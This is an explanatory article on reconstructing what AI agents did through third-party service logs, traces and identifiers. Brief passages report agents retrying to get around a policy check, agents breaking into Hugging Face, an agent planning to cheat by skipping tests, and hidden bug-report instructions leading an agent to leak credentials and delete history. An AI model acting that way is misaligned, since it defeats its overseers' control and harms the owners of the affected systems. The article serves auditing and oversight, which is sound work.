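# Reconstructing what AI agents did through third-party services

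## How an agent's call reaches a third-party service, and who records it

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the model's output can delete a file, send an email or change code. Many of these actions take place on other organisations' systems. For example, a firm may rent its file storage and email from outside companies, and its agent acts by sending them requests. If a file goes missing, several organisations may each hold part of the evidence, in records they keep for their own purposes. Reconstruction means combining those records into an account of the agent's actions that holds up when someone disputes it.

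*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside system, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The paper argues that in most agent systems now in use, nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible, because the available logging tools often leave out failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers from one agent to another.

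### The parts of the system

Some of a model's output takes the form of *tool calls*, which are structured requests for operations, such as deleting a folder, with the details filled in. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so separate software, called the *harness*, has to carry out these requests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that executes between model calls. It parses tool calls, runs them, turns the results into text for the model, assembles each new prompt and condenses the history when it grows too long. Other papers, including *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), use "scaffolding" to mean much the same thing.

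The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent. Often the operator rents the model from a developer such as Anthropic and runs the harness on its own machines. A *third-party service* is one that another organisation runs. The agent reaches it through an *API* (application programming interface), a set of operations that programs can request over a network, each with a fixed format for the request and the response. Before acting on a request, the service checks the request's *credential*, a key or token that the service accepts as proof of the right to act. Anyone who holds the credential can use it, and several agents may hold the same one.

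### The missing folder

Suppose a firm rents file storage and email from one office-software company, and both services accept the same credential. An employee tells an agent to archive the firm's old reports. At 14:00 UTC the agent lists the contents of the reports folder. At 14:02 and again at 14:03 it copies a folder into the archive, at 14:05 it deletes a folder, and at 14:06 it emails the employee to say the job is done. It makes all five calls with a credential the firm's other agents also use. The next morning a colleague finds a folder missing.

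Nothing yet connects the missing folder to the agent's delete call. Another agent with the same credential might have deleted it, or a person might have moved it overnight. The agent's call at 14:05 might have failed or removed a different folder.

### The path of a single call

The delete at 14:05 starts as a tool call in the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool call has a unique ID, the name of the tool and an input, which here would be the folder's path. The harness writes the call into the *transcript*, its record of one agent run. The transcript holds the inputs, the tool calls, the results and, if the harness keeps it, the model's reasoning. The operator's engineers can normally read the transcript, and the company that serves the model may hold its own copy of the model's inputs and outputs, but the storage company has neither record.

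At this point, no folder has been deleted. A delete call in a transcript is evidence that the model requested a deletion, but the harness may still refuse it or hold it until a person approves. If the harness refuses, the storage company receives no request, so its log won't include the attempt. Only the operator can have evidence of it, along with the company that serves the model if that company keeps the model's output. Nian and colleagues extend their email case to show why this matters. The agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent retried with altered content, and a human approved the second attempt. An auditor who has only the final email cannot tell whether it was sent in the normal way or was a retry that got around the policy.

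If the harness goes ahead, its code turns the tool call into a request to the service's API and attaches the credential, which is usually stored in the harness's configuration and does not appear in the model's text. Operators vary in what they record at this step. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes fairly full records for a commercial agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. The product writes one event when a tool starts and another when it ends, with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and an ID that pairs the two events. It also writes a separate event for each approval or rejection by a person. The events go to a monitoring database in the customer's cloud account, where permission settings determine who may query them.

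The fields Microsoft lists do not include the credential. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record whether the agent gained access to each tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, through an account the agent created, or without a credential because the tool required none. In the missing-folder case, this record would show whose permissions the agent was using, but it would not identify the agent, since several use the same credential.

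Many organisations send such requests through a *gateway*, a server that receives requests from many programs, checks them against rules and forwards them. A gateway's log typically records the time, the sender's network address, the destination and the response's status code, but often omits the contents. Whoever runs the gateway can read the log, which may be the operator's network team or the gateway's vendor. The storage company receives the request from the gateway's address, and some gateways also replace the sender's credential with their own, so every agent in the firm may look identical in the storage company's log.

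The storage service checks that the credential is valid and that it permits the deletion of this folder. It then deletes the folder or refuses, and in either case it may write an entry in its *audit log*, a record whose purpose is to establish later who did what, when and with what outcome. CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a well-documented instance. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, an entry can give:

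- the identity that made the request, and the address and client program it came from
- the operation and its parameters
- the time at which the request completed, by the clock of the machine that served it
- the error, if there was one, including a refusal for lack of permission
- a *request ID*, a label for this one request, which the service itself generates

A sample entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* shows that a user named Mary_Major used AWS's command-line program to start a log called "myTrail" at 21:33:41 UTC on 19 July 2023.

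The service's own staff can read its audit log, and the customer can read whatever part of it the company makes available. Sometimes two customers get a record of the same action, as when one AWS account uses an encryption key that another account owns and AWS sends a separate event to each. In the example, the firm is the storage company's customer, so it can probably get the 14:05 entry itself. If the agent had deleted a folder in a business partner's account, the firm would probably have to ask the partner or the storage company for the entry.

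The answer comes back by the same route, usually with a status code and often with the request ID. The harness puts it into a result block marked with the ID of the original tool call, then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's earlier response and the result. This repeats until the model's response ends for some reason other than a tool call. The transcript records the result as the harness passed it on, which may be shorter than what the service returned. Ezell and colleagues mention a software agent that fails to fix a bug because the harness does not pass on all the terminal's error messages. The agent's email at 14:06 could be wrong for the same reason. If the harness cut off a warning that one of the copies was incomplete, the email would report success, and a reader of the transcript would have no reason to doubt it.

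The path changes when the model's developer runs the tool. Anthropic runs its own web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search tools on its servers, and a single request from the operator can set off several searches before a response comes back. The operator receives a list of what ran and what it returned, but the operator's gateway has no record of the outgoing requests because they never passed through it. Anthropic and the sites its servers contacted hold the first-hand records of those requests.

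### Transcripts, debugging logs, traces and audit logs

An investigator who asks for "the logs" may receive any of four kinds of record, which people built for different jobs.

The transcript is the richest in content, because it contains the instructions and the text that the agent read, but it can lack approvals and timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without timestamps, an investigator could put the agent's five calls in order but could not match the fourth by time to a storage entry stamped 14:05. Microsoft's product records both times and approvals, so the gap comes from what developers chose to log.

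Programmers use a *debugging log* to find faults in their own software. It contains whatever messages they thought useful, and these change between versions of the program. It may show a time-out or an automatic retry that appears nowhere else, but nobody guarantees that it is complete.

A *distributed trace* follows one job through several programs. Each program reports when its steps started and ended, and labels every step with the same *trace ID*, which the programs pass along with the job. Staff can use the trace ID in Microsoft's events to follow a request from the user's message through the model's work and the tool calls to the final response. Engineers use traces mostly to find slow or failing steps, and many systems keep only a sample of them, so a missing trace for 14:05 would prove little.

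Audit logs are kept to answer questions about past activity. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations. It defines an *audit trail* more strictly, as a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation from beginning to result. A log can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. They say it has good *action coverage*, because the action appears in the record, but poor *record fidelity*, because it lacks the detail needed to reconstruct the action.

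One database may do several of these jobs, so a record's name is not a reliable guide to its contents. For example, Microsoft describes its events as an audit trail, but they also contain trace IDs and the full inputs and outputs of tools.

### The investigator's questions

For the missing folder, a complete account would answer seven questions.

1. Which operation took place? A deletion, a move and a change of name all look alike to a colleague who finds a gap where a folder used to be.
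2. On what object? The agent handled several folders within six minutes.
3. By which agent, if it was an agent at all?
4. When?
5. On whose authority? The employee asked for the reports to go into an archive, which may or may not include permission to delete the originals.
6. With what effect? The service may have erased the folder, moved it to a recycle bin or refused the request.
7. Why?

The storage company's audit log can provide evidence on the first six. General standards for such logs cover similar information. NIST requires audit records to include the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identities involved, as set out in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services. *Auditing*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of machines,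 lists seven questions that an administrator can answer from Kubernetes' records: what happened, when, who initiated it, what it happened to, where the system observed it, where it came from and where it was going. Neither list includes the reason for an action, and AWS has no dedicated field for one.

The omission follows from how requests work. To delete a folder, the service needs the operation, the path and a valid credential. It doesn't need the employee's instruction, the documents the agent read or the model's reasoning, and normally none of these leaves the operator and its model supplier. Sometimes a request does include a reason, as when a programmer's tool attaches a message to a code change, or in the body of the 14:06 email. But the model wrote that text too, so it is the agent's description of its own action and needs checking like any other.

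A record can also be relevant to a question without settling it. On the third question, the storage log identifies a credential, but several agents use that credential. On the fifth, the log can show that the service accepted the credential for a deletion, but not whether anyone at the firm wanted the deletion. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain from user to agent to skill (an add-on that packages a procedure for the agent) to tool to service. In one of their cases, agent A hands a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party skill that calls an outside API. The log records B's call but nothing about A.

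To answer the last question, an investigator needs the operator's records, above all the transcript. It may contain an ambiguous instruction, or a document with a planted instruction to delete something. The model's written reasoning can also help. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests, but they warn that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Even finding the step where a run went wrong can be hard. Shah and Kathrotia report that in early tests on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of three methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

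A transcript can also contain more than the model received. When a harness condenses a long history, it may drop instructions that the user gave at the start. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, condensing methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. If the employee had written "keep the originals" at the start, the full transcript would still contain those words at 14:05, but the prompt might not. The investigator would need the exact prompt that the harness sent just before the delete call to learn whether the agent disregarded the instruction or no longer had it.

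## What a service's log shows of an action

Suppose the firm gets the storage company's audit log and finds an entry for a delete call at 14:05, with the missing folder's path in it. This looks like proof that somebody deleted the folder, but it may be proof of less. An entry of this kind can support up to four claims:

- Someone attempted the deletion.
- The service received the request.
- The service accepted the request, meaning that it found it valid and permitted and undertook to carry it out.
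- The deletion took effect.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the next. An entry in a service's own log is direct evidence that the service received a request, and therefore that some program sent it. The log doesn't show attempts that the harness blocked. Outcome fields, such as the error code in CloudTrail, show whether the service accepted the request. The request's effect is the hardest to establish from a log, because a service usually records its response, which it may send before the work is finished and which may omit most of what changed.

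### Entries that are easy to misread

Some cloud services let a caller test a request without carrying it out, which programmers call a *dry run*. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the intrusion, as saying that every destructive cloud call the agent made had the setting DryRun=True. He took this as a sign that the agent was mapping out what it could do, not trying to break things.

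EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has a DryRun parameter. If the caller has permission for the operation, EC2 changes nothing and returns an error called DryRunOperation, which AWS defines as meaning that the request would have succeeded without the parameter. The log entry for a dry run of "terminate this machine" therefore contains the name of a destructive operation and an error code. A reader who goes by the operation's name will wrongly think that the caller destroyed a machine, and one who treats every error as a refusal will wrongly think that the credential lacked permission.

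Dry runs recorded in the original log can also be missing from the copy that an investigator searches. In *CloudTrail - Client.DryRunOperation*, a thread on AWS's user forum, a customer complains that these entries create noise in a monitoring system and asks how to filter them out before they reach it. One reply recommends keeping them in the original log for audits and excluding them from alerts and searches. Another suggests a storage product that can drop them as they arrive. In an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, the dropped entries would be the evidence of what the agent was testing, so it matters whether the investigator has the original log or a filtered copy.

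Timeouts cause the opposite error. Suppose the storage service deletes the folder at 14:05, but the connection fails before the reply gets back. The harness records a timeout in the transcript, and the agent tries again. The folder is already gone, so the service returns a "not found" error. The transcript now contains two failures and no success, so someone reading only the transcript would conclude that the agent deleted nothing. The service's log would correctly record a successful deletion followed by a failed one.

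Whether an operation continues after a timeout can depend on a setting in the request. Programs can send commands to a database through AWS's RDS Data API. According to AWS's *ExecuteStatement*, a command stops by default when the call times out, but the caller can set it to continue. AWS recommends this for commands that alter the database's structure, because stopping them halfway may corrupt it. A timeout in a transcript can therefore mean that the change stopped or that it went ahead after the agent stopped waiting. AWS's sample log entry for this interface includes the setting, so an investigator can at least find out whether the command was set to continue.

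A service may also accept work that fails later. HTTP, the protocol most APIs use, has a status code, 202, for requests the server has accepted but not finished processing. Email works in much the same way. Suppose the mail service accepts the agent's message at 14:06 and returns a success code, but an hour later the recipient's mail server rejects it. The 14:06 log entry is accurate, yet the message never arrived. If the agent's run ended at 14:06, the transcript won't contain the failure either. The investigator needs a later record, such as the mail service's delivery log or the non-delivery notice.

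A program can group several database commands into a *transaction*, whose changes become permanent only when the program sends a final "commit" command. The RDS Data API commits changes automatically only for calls outside a transaction. CloudTrail can record the commands and the commit as separate entries, so an entry for a successful command inside a transaction is weak evidence of a lasting change unless the investigator also finds the commit.

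A service's log may show that an action took place but not how much it changed. One short line of SQL, the language programs use to query and change databases, can alter a million rows. In AWS's sample log entry for a call that runs SQL, asterisks replace the SQL text and the database name, and the response field is empty. The entry gives the user, the time and the group of database servers, but it would look the same whether the command changed one row or a million. AWS's interface returns the number of updated records to the caller, so the operator's transcript may contain the count.

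The database's own audit log may contain more detail. For MySQL and MariaDB, two common database programs, AWS's *Audit trails* treats this log as separate from CloudTrail and says one of its purposes is to find out who viewed or modified sensitive data. An investigator who asks the cloud provider only for CloudTrail would miss it. Even the text of the SQL command doesn't contain the rows' old values, which have to come from a backup or the database's record of changes.

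File storage can be easier to investigate. AWS's *Logging data events* mentions a filter that excludes from the log the individual objects deleted by one bulk-delete call in S3, AWS's file storage service. A customer who logs these deletions and leaves the filter off can therefore get a record of each deleted object as well as the bulk call.

### Action coverage and record fidelity

Nian and colleagues distinguish action coverage from record fidelity and give a formula for each, so that engineers can measure gaps like these.

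Let $S_{rel}$ be the set of relevant actions in a run, which the people responsible for the system choose in advance. For an action $s$, let $\hat F(s)$ be the set of fields about it that an investigator can recover from all the entries in the record taken together. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions for which the record contains at least one field:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{rel} : \hat F(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

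Fidelity applies only to the actions that appear in the record, which form the set $S_{cov}$. Let $F_{obs}(s)$ be the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct what action $s$ did to the outside world. *Record fidelity* is the average share of those fields that the record preserves:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

If a run has no relevant actions, both measures equal 1 by convention, since nothing is missing. If it has relevant actions and the record contains none of them, fidelity is 0. A log with an entry for every tool call but no arguments or results has a coverage of 1 and a fidelity near 0. A log that includes only a tenth of the calls, but records those in full, has low coverage and high fidelity.

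The missing-folder example has five relevant actions. Assume the office-software company logs changes and sent emails but not reads, and that its entries contain no outcomes. The operator's transcript contains arguments and results but no times. The table counts the fields each source would supply.

| Call | Fields needed | From the company's log | From log and transcript together |
|---|---|---|---|
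| 14:00, list | operation, time, folder, names returned | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 14:02, copy | operation, time, source, destination, outcome | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 14:03, copy | operation, time, source, destination, outcome | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 14:05, delete | operation, time, folder, outcome, whether erased or recycled | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 14:06, email | operation, time, recipient, text, outcome | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

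With the company's log alone, coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. Fidelity is the average over the four recorded calls, (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.7. Adding the transcript raises coverage to 1 and fidelity to (0.75 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 1)/5 = 0.91.

Even with the good second result, the record doesn't show whether the service erased the folder or put it in a recycle bin, which is what the firm most wants to know. The average gives that field no more weight than the time of the email. Fidelity also measures only whether a field is present, not whether it is true. If the harness had cut off a warning about one of the copies, the formula would still count the outcome as recovered.

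The calculation also assumes that the investigator knows which transcript entry and which log entry describe the same call. In the example, matching them would take some work because several agents use the same credential and the transcript has no times. If the investigator can't match the two entries for the deletion, the combined figure of 0.91 has no practical meaning.

In a real incident, nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone, because the denominator includes actions missing from the log. The measure is more useful in a test, where engineers run an agent on prepared tasks, keep an independent list of everything it did, and compare that list with the log. They would still have to decide what score is good enough, as Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to each deployment and offer no guidance on setting them.

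One missing field can matter more than a low score. Suppose the firm requires a person's approval before an agent deletes a folder. If no entry records approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this and point out that later analysis can't recover a field that was missing from every entry and left no trace elsewhere.

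A full list of actions also doesn't show why the agent took them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which hidden instructions in a bug report lead an agent to leak a developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history. The logs contain only legitimate-looking tool calls.

### What *Auditable Agents* measured

Nian and colleagues report no coverage or fidelity values for any existing agent system. Their evidence about existing systems comes from Agent Audit, a program some of them helped to build, which looks for security flaws in source code without running it. They used a report of its results on six open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Of the 617 findings listed, the program rated 269 critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings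 concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to meet the stricter requirements of an audit.

That may be right, but a count of security flaws is a poor measure of logging, because a tool that accepts unchecked input can still log every call in full and a secure tool may log nothing. The number of findings is also uncertain. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and then automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. The paper attributes most of these to OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the rate may be lower for other projects, but the result is still a reason not to treat 617 as a count of confirmed faults.

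More direct evidence on whether good records are practical comes from the paper's tests of Aegis, another of the group's programs. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. In tests it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. This suggests that operators can record tool calls in detail without much delay, but it doesn't show that third-party services will do the same.

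Nian and colleagues also tested a method for cases in which the logs are missing. It makes small statistical changes to each agent's text so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was 22% to 24%, against at most 4% for the methods they compared it with. The method could help show which agent wrote the email at 14:06, but a delete request contains almost no text to analyse.

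All three sets of results come from the group's own tools, and the paper acknowledges that the group never carried out a complete audit of any working system. It is still unknown how much of what deployed agents do appears in usable records.

### CloudTrail's management events and data events

For commercial services, the best available evidence is the documentation, which describes what a service can log and what it logs by default. In AWS, these differ greatly. CloudTrail divides most activity into *management events* and *data events*. Management events are operations on the account's resources and settings, such as creating a network, changing a user's permissions or signing in. Data events are operations on what the resources contain, such as reading a file, deleting a database item or publishing a message.

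CloudTrail logs management events by default and data events only if the customer turns them on, at extra cost. Even when logged, data events don't appear in CloudTrail's Event history, according to AWS's support pages. AWS's *WKLD.07* explains that the default events for S3 don't capture reads or writes of individual objects, and it recommends logging data events for any storage that holds sensitive or business-critical data.

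If the firm in the example kept its reports in S3 with the default settings, CloudTrail would have no entries for the two copies or the deletion, and coverage of the five calls would be at most 0.4. The log would record a change to the storage area's permissions but not the loss of every file in it. Customers can also turn on only some data events to save money. A firm that logs deletions but not reads would find the 14:05 call but couldn't tell from CloudTrail which files the agent had opened beforehand.

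The same default applies to AWS's own AI products. The data events listed in AWS's documentation include activity on models in Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and on the browser, code interpreter and memory it supplies for agents. An operator that runs its agents on AWS has to turn on logging for these events as well.

Even with data events on, a CloudTrail entry records only part of a call. CloudTrail omits the request parameters from an ordinary entry if they exceed 100 KB, and the response field is always empty for read-only calls. An investigator can therefore learn when the agent read a file but not what the file contained, which matters if someone has changed it since. The standard fields also don't include the state of an object before or after the call. If the customer had turned on versioning in S3, which keeps earlier versions of overwritten or deleted objects, the missing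 files may still exist even though the log records a successful delete.

A missing entry is weaker evidence than a recorded one. AWS's *Amazon RDS Data API events* describes delivery of events to CloudTrail as "best effort". CloudTrail also has a field for events that arrived late or needed correction, for reasons that include a rare outage of the logging service. An investigator who finds no entry should first check whether the customer had turned on logging for that type of event, then whether the entry could have been delayed or lost.

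### GitHub and Microsoft 365

GitHub, where many coding agents work, stores software projects in *repositories*. Much of its audit log records who created or deleted a repository, changed a person's access or altered a security setting. For customers on its Enterprise Cloud plan, the log also covers the operations that copy code out of a repository or send changes into it. As of 2025, those entries did not appear in searches of the log on GitHub's website, so an administrator had to export them or collect them through an API or a continuous feed. A record of API requests was available only through the feed, and only if the customer turned it on.

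A log entry for a copied repository shows that someone took the code, but not which files they later read on their own machine. Log entries also don't contain the code, but an investigator can usually find what changed in the repository itself. Each saved change, or *commit*, identifies an exact version of the files, so the investigator can compare the code before and after an agent's work. This is better evidence of the effect than CloudTrail normally provides. It may be incomplete, because a user with sufficient permission can replace a branch's history and leave out the old commits.

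Microsoft 365, which combines email with file storage, is closest to the missing-folder example. Its audit log records moving a folder to the recycle bin and deleting it from there as separate operations, so it can supply the field missing from the table. It also records when a user opens a file, though as of 2025 it would not log another access by the same user to the same file for five minutes. An agent can do a lot in that time, and the example agent completed its whole job in six minutes. The entries identify the file but don't contain its text. If the customer keeps earlier versions of the file, they are in the storage service's version history.

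For email, the most useful record of reading is Microsoft's MailItemsAccessed event. When a program opens individual messages, the event lists their identifiers, and one record may combine several accesses within two minutes. When a program downloads a whole folder, the event lists only the folder, so an investigator has to assume that the program obtained every message in it. If a mailbox produces more than 1,000 records of individual access in less than 24 hours, Microsoft stops recording individual access to it for the next 24 hours. An agent that works through a large mailbox one message at a time could reach that limit.

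### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

Until 2023, whether a customer had these email records depended on what it paid. In May and June of that year, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and believes to be based in China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft 365's mail service. Its targets included the US State and Commerce Departments. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge tokens that the service accepted as proof of a login, so its requests looked authorised.

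State Department staff discovered the intrusion in mid-June when an alert they had written for MailItemsAccessed events picked up an unfamiliar application reading the department's mail. At the time, Microsoft supplied these events only to customers who, like the State Department, had its premium audit service, which came with its more expensive licences. A customer on the standard service had no MailItemsAccessed records, even though the service had accepted the same kind of requests, so it could neither have set up the same alert nor worked out later from those records which messages the group had read.

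In July 2023, after criticism from US officials and security researchers, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of event at no extra charge. It also said it would extend the default storage period. US federal agencies began to receive the expanded logs in February 2024. The change didn't create records for earlier periods, so an investigator who finds no email-access entries from early 2023 has to check which licence the customer held then before concluding that nobody read the mail.

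## Identifiers and how they join records

The storage company's log for that afternoon may contain hundreds of delete requests made with the shared credential, and the investigator has to show which of them matches the one delete call in the transcript. This step is called a *join*, the database term for combining rows from two tables that share a value.

Two records can be joined only if both contain the same value, which is usually an identifier. Which records contain that identifier depends on who creates it and who else receives it.

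### The identifiers

| Identifier | Who creates it | Who sees it | Is it unique? | Can the caller forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request ID | the service | the service, and the caller if a response arrives | normally, within that service | not in the service's log |
| Tool-call ID | the model's supplier or the harness | the supplier and the operator | usually, at least within one run | the operator can, in its own records |
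| Trace ID | the first program in the job that supports tracing | every program that receives it | almost certainly, if random | yes |
| Idempotency key | the caller | the caller and the service | to one intended action; retries reuse it | yes |
| Object ID | the service, though users choose names and paths | anyone with access to the object | an internal ID is; a path can be reused | not an ID that the service assigns |
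| Content hash | anyone who has the content | anyone who has the content or the hash | to the content, not to the event | a caller can report a false one |
| Network address | the network's owner | the service and any gateway | no, many programs may share one | hard to fake, easy to hide |
| Client name | the client program's developer | the service | no | yes |

The request ID is usually the best way to connect an operator's records to a service's, because the service creates it and the caller can't change it in the service's log. But the operator has the ID only if the response arrives and the harness saves it. Many services send it in the response's *headers*, short named fields sent separately from the main content, so a harness that saves only the content will lose it. When AWS gives two customers a record of the same action, it also puts the same shared event ID in both entries, so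 the customers can confirm that the entries describe one action.

Some "request IDs" come from the caller instead. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, the application's *client* sends requests to a *server*, a program that offers the tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every request needs an ID, but it only has to differ from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests. Thousands of clients can therefore each use the ID "2" many times a day. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, part of the documentation for a Ruby library, the caller also supplies a field named `request_id` with the value "req_456". An investigator who finds such a field has to check which side filled it in.

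The tool-call ID connects a call to its result inside the transcript, but the third-party service usually doesn't receive it. The harness handles both the tool-call ID and the service's request ID, so it's the natural place to record them together. If the harness doesn't record the pair, the investigator needs another way to match the transcript to the service's log.

An *idempotency key* is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid doing the work twice. Stripe, a payments company, saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result for any repeat. The harness can log the key before it sends the request, so the operator has it even if the connection fails and the request ID never arrives. The AWS request that starts a virtual machine can include such a key, called a client token, which CloudTrail can record among the request's parameters.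 Stripe's keys have no effect on delete requests, because repeating a deletion changes nothing. If the storage company follows the same practice, the investigator could use keys for the two copies but not for the deletion.

A folder's path is a weak object ID, because someone can delete a folder and create another at the same path. Many storage services also give each folder an internal ID that stays the same when a user moves or renames the folder. For the 14:06 email, the nearest equivalent is the Message-ID, which the sender's mail system puts in the message. The recipient's company receives the Message-ID too, so the two companies can use it to compare records, but a sender can set it to anything.

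A *content hash* is a short value calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash, so two companies can compare hashes to check that they hold the same file without showing it to each other. But if three agents download the same report, all three copies have the same hash, so the hash can't identify a single download. A commit ID in Git, the version-control software used on GitHub, comes much closer to identifying a single event because Git calculates it from the files, the author, the time, the message and the previous commit.

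Network addresses and client names work better for ruling out a match than for proving one. A caller can't easily fake its address on a working connection, because replies have to reach the caller, but it can send requests through another machine. Client names are even weaker evidence. Model Context Protocol documentation warns that the protocol doesn't verify the names clients and servers report about themselves, and that developers shouldn't base security decisions on them.

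### The W3C Trace Context headers

Before programs can share a trace ID, they have to agree on where to put it and how to write it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, settled this for HTTP in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021). The standard defines two headers, `traceparent` and `tracestate`. It gives this example of the first:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

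Hyphens separate its four fields, which use hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f):

- **Version** (`00`): two digits for the version of the format. The value `ff` is invalid.
- **Trace ID** (the next 32 digits): the label for the whole job. The standard recommends a random value and forbids all zeros.
- **Parent ID** (the next 16 digits): the caller's label for this particular request. A program that takes part in the trace puts a new value here for each request it sends.
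- **Trace flags** (`01`): two digits for a set of on-off settings. This version defines only one, called *sampled*. If it is on, the caller may have recorded trace data, and if it is off, the caller didn't.

Suppose the harness sends this header with the delete request at 14:05. Its tracing software records the step as a *span*, an entry with a start time, an end time and the ID `b7ad6b7169203331`. The storage service records the incoming request as another span, with that ID as its parent. An investigator who has both spans can use the trace ID to show that they belong to the same job, and the parent ID to show which of the agent's five calls produced the request. With only the trace ID, the investigator would need other fields to tell the delete from the copies.

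The second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries in which tracing products keep their own data, with the most recent on the left. The standard gives an example with two invented products, Congo and Rojo. A client that uses Congo calls a server that uses Rojo, and Rojo adds its entry to the left of Congo's. If the job later returns to a system that uses Congo, Congo replaces its old entry with a new one on the far left, so the header does not keep a full history of the job's path.

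None of these fields proves who sent a request. Any caller can copy a trace ID it has seen or make one up, so an outsider could make its own request look like part of the agent's job. W3C announced that a later version of the standard adds a flag for random trace IDs, but a caller can set that flag falsely too.

### Why traces stop at company boundaries

Google (2019) wrote that it had helped design the standard's header so that developers could follow requests through parts they don't directly control, such as managed cloud services and network hardware. Nearly six years later, W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still listed as a problem that traces break when a system along the way loses the trace information or restarts the trace.

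Services sometimes have good reasons to restart a trace. A trace ID lets the receiving company connect several requests from one customer and make guesses about the caller. *Trace Context* warns that if a public service continues every trace marked as sampled, an attacker can overload it with tracing work, run up its bill with a tracing supplier, or reuse trace IDs until the monitoring data becomes useless. The standard allows a service to start a new trace to avoid these risks, but asks tracing suppliers to keep restarts to a minimum. For example, a service might restart traces only for login requests to or from outside companies.

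Traces also end by accident. A gateway may remove headers it doesn't recognise, or a service may put a job in a queue and fail to save the trace ID with it. Even if the header arrives intact, sampling can leave out one company's part of the trace, because the sampled flag is only a recommendation and a busy service may record fewer traces than its callers request.

Even a perfect trace may be of little use to the operator, because the storage company's spans normally go to its own engineers, not its customers. Customers can get the audit log, but it may have no field for the caller's trace ID. CloudTrail's standard fields, for example, include the service's request ID but not a trace ID from the caller. The working group's charter includes plans to carry trace information in responses as well as requests, which could give the caller a label from the service. For now, the most practical approach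 is for the harness to store the service's request ID in its own span. The investigator can then follow the trace as far as the storage company and use the request ID to find the matching entry in the audit log.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Trace Context standardises the labels that programs pass to each other, but not the contents of the spans. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting traces and other monitoring data, publishes conventions for naming a span's fields, including a set for generative AI that covers several kinds of agent activity. According to Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, a span for a tool call should be named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name, and a span for an agent run should be named `invoke_agent` followed by the agent's name. Other fields can hold the conversation ID and the tool-call ID, which connect a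 span to the transcript. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can already send data with conversation IDs and tool names, according to Honeycomb's documentation.

The conventions for generative AI and MCP aren't stable yet. They still had the status "Development" as of May 2026, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the `execute_tool` span's name. OpenTelemetry has since marked the MCP fields in its registry as moved to a separate repository for generative AI. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes that repository as still in Development and changing independently.

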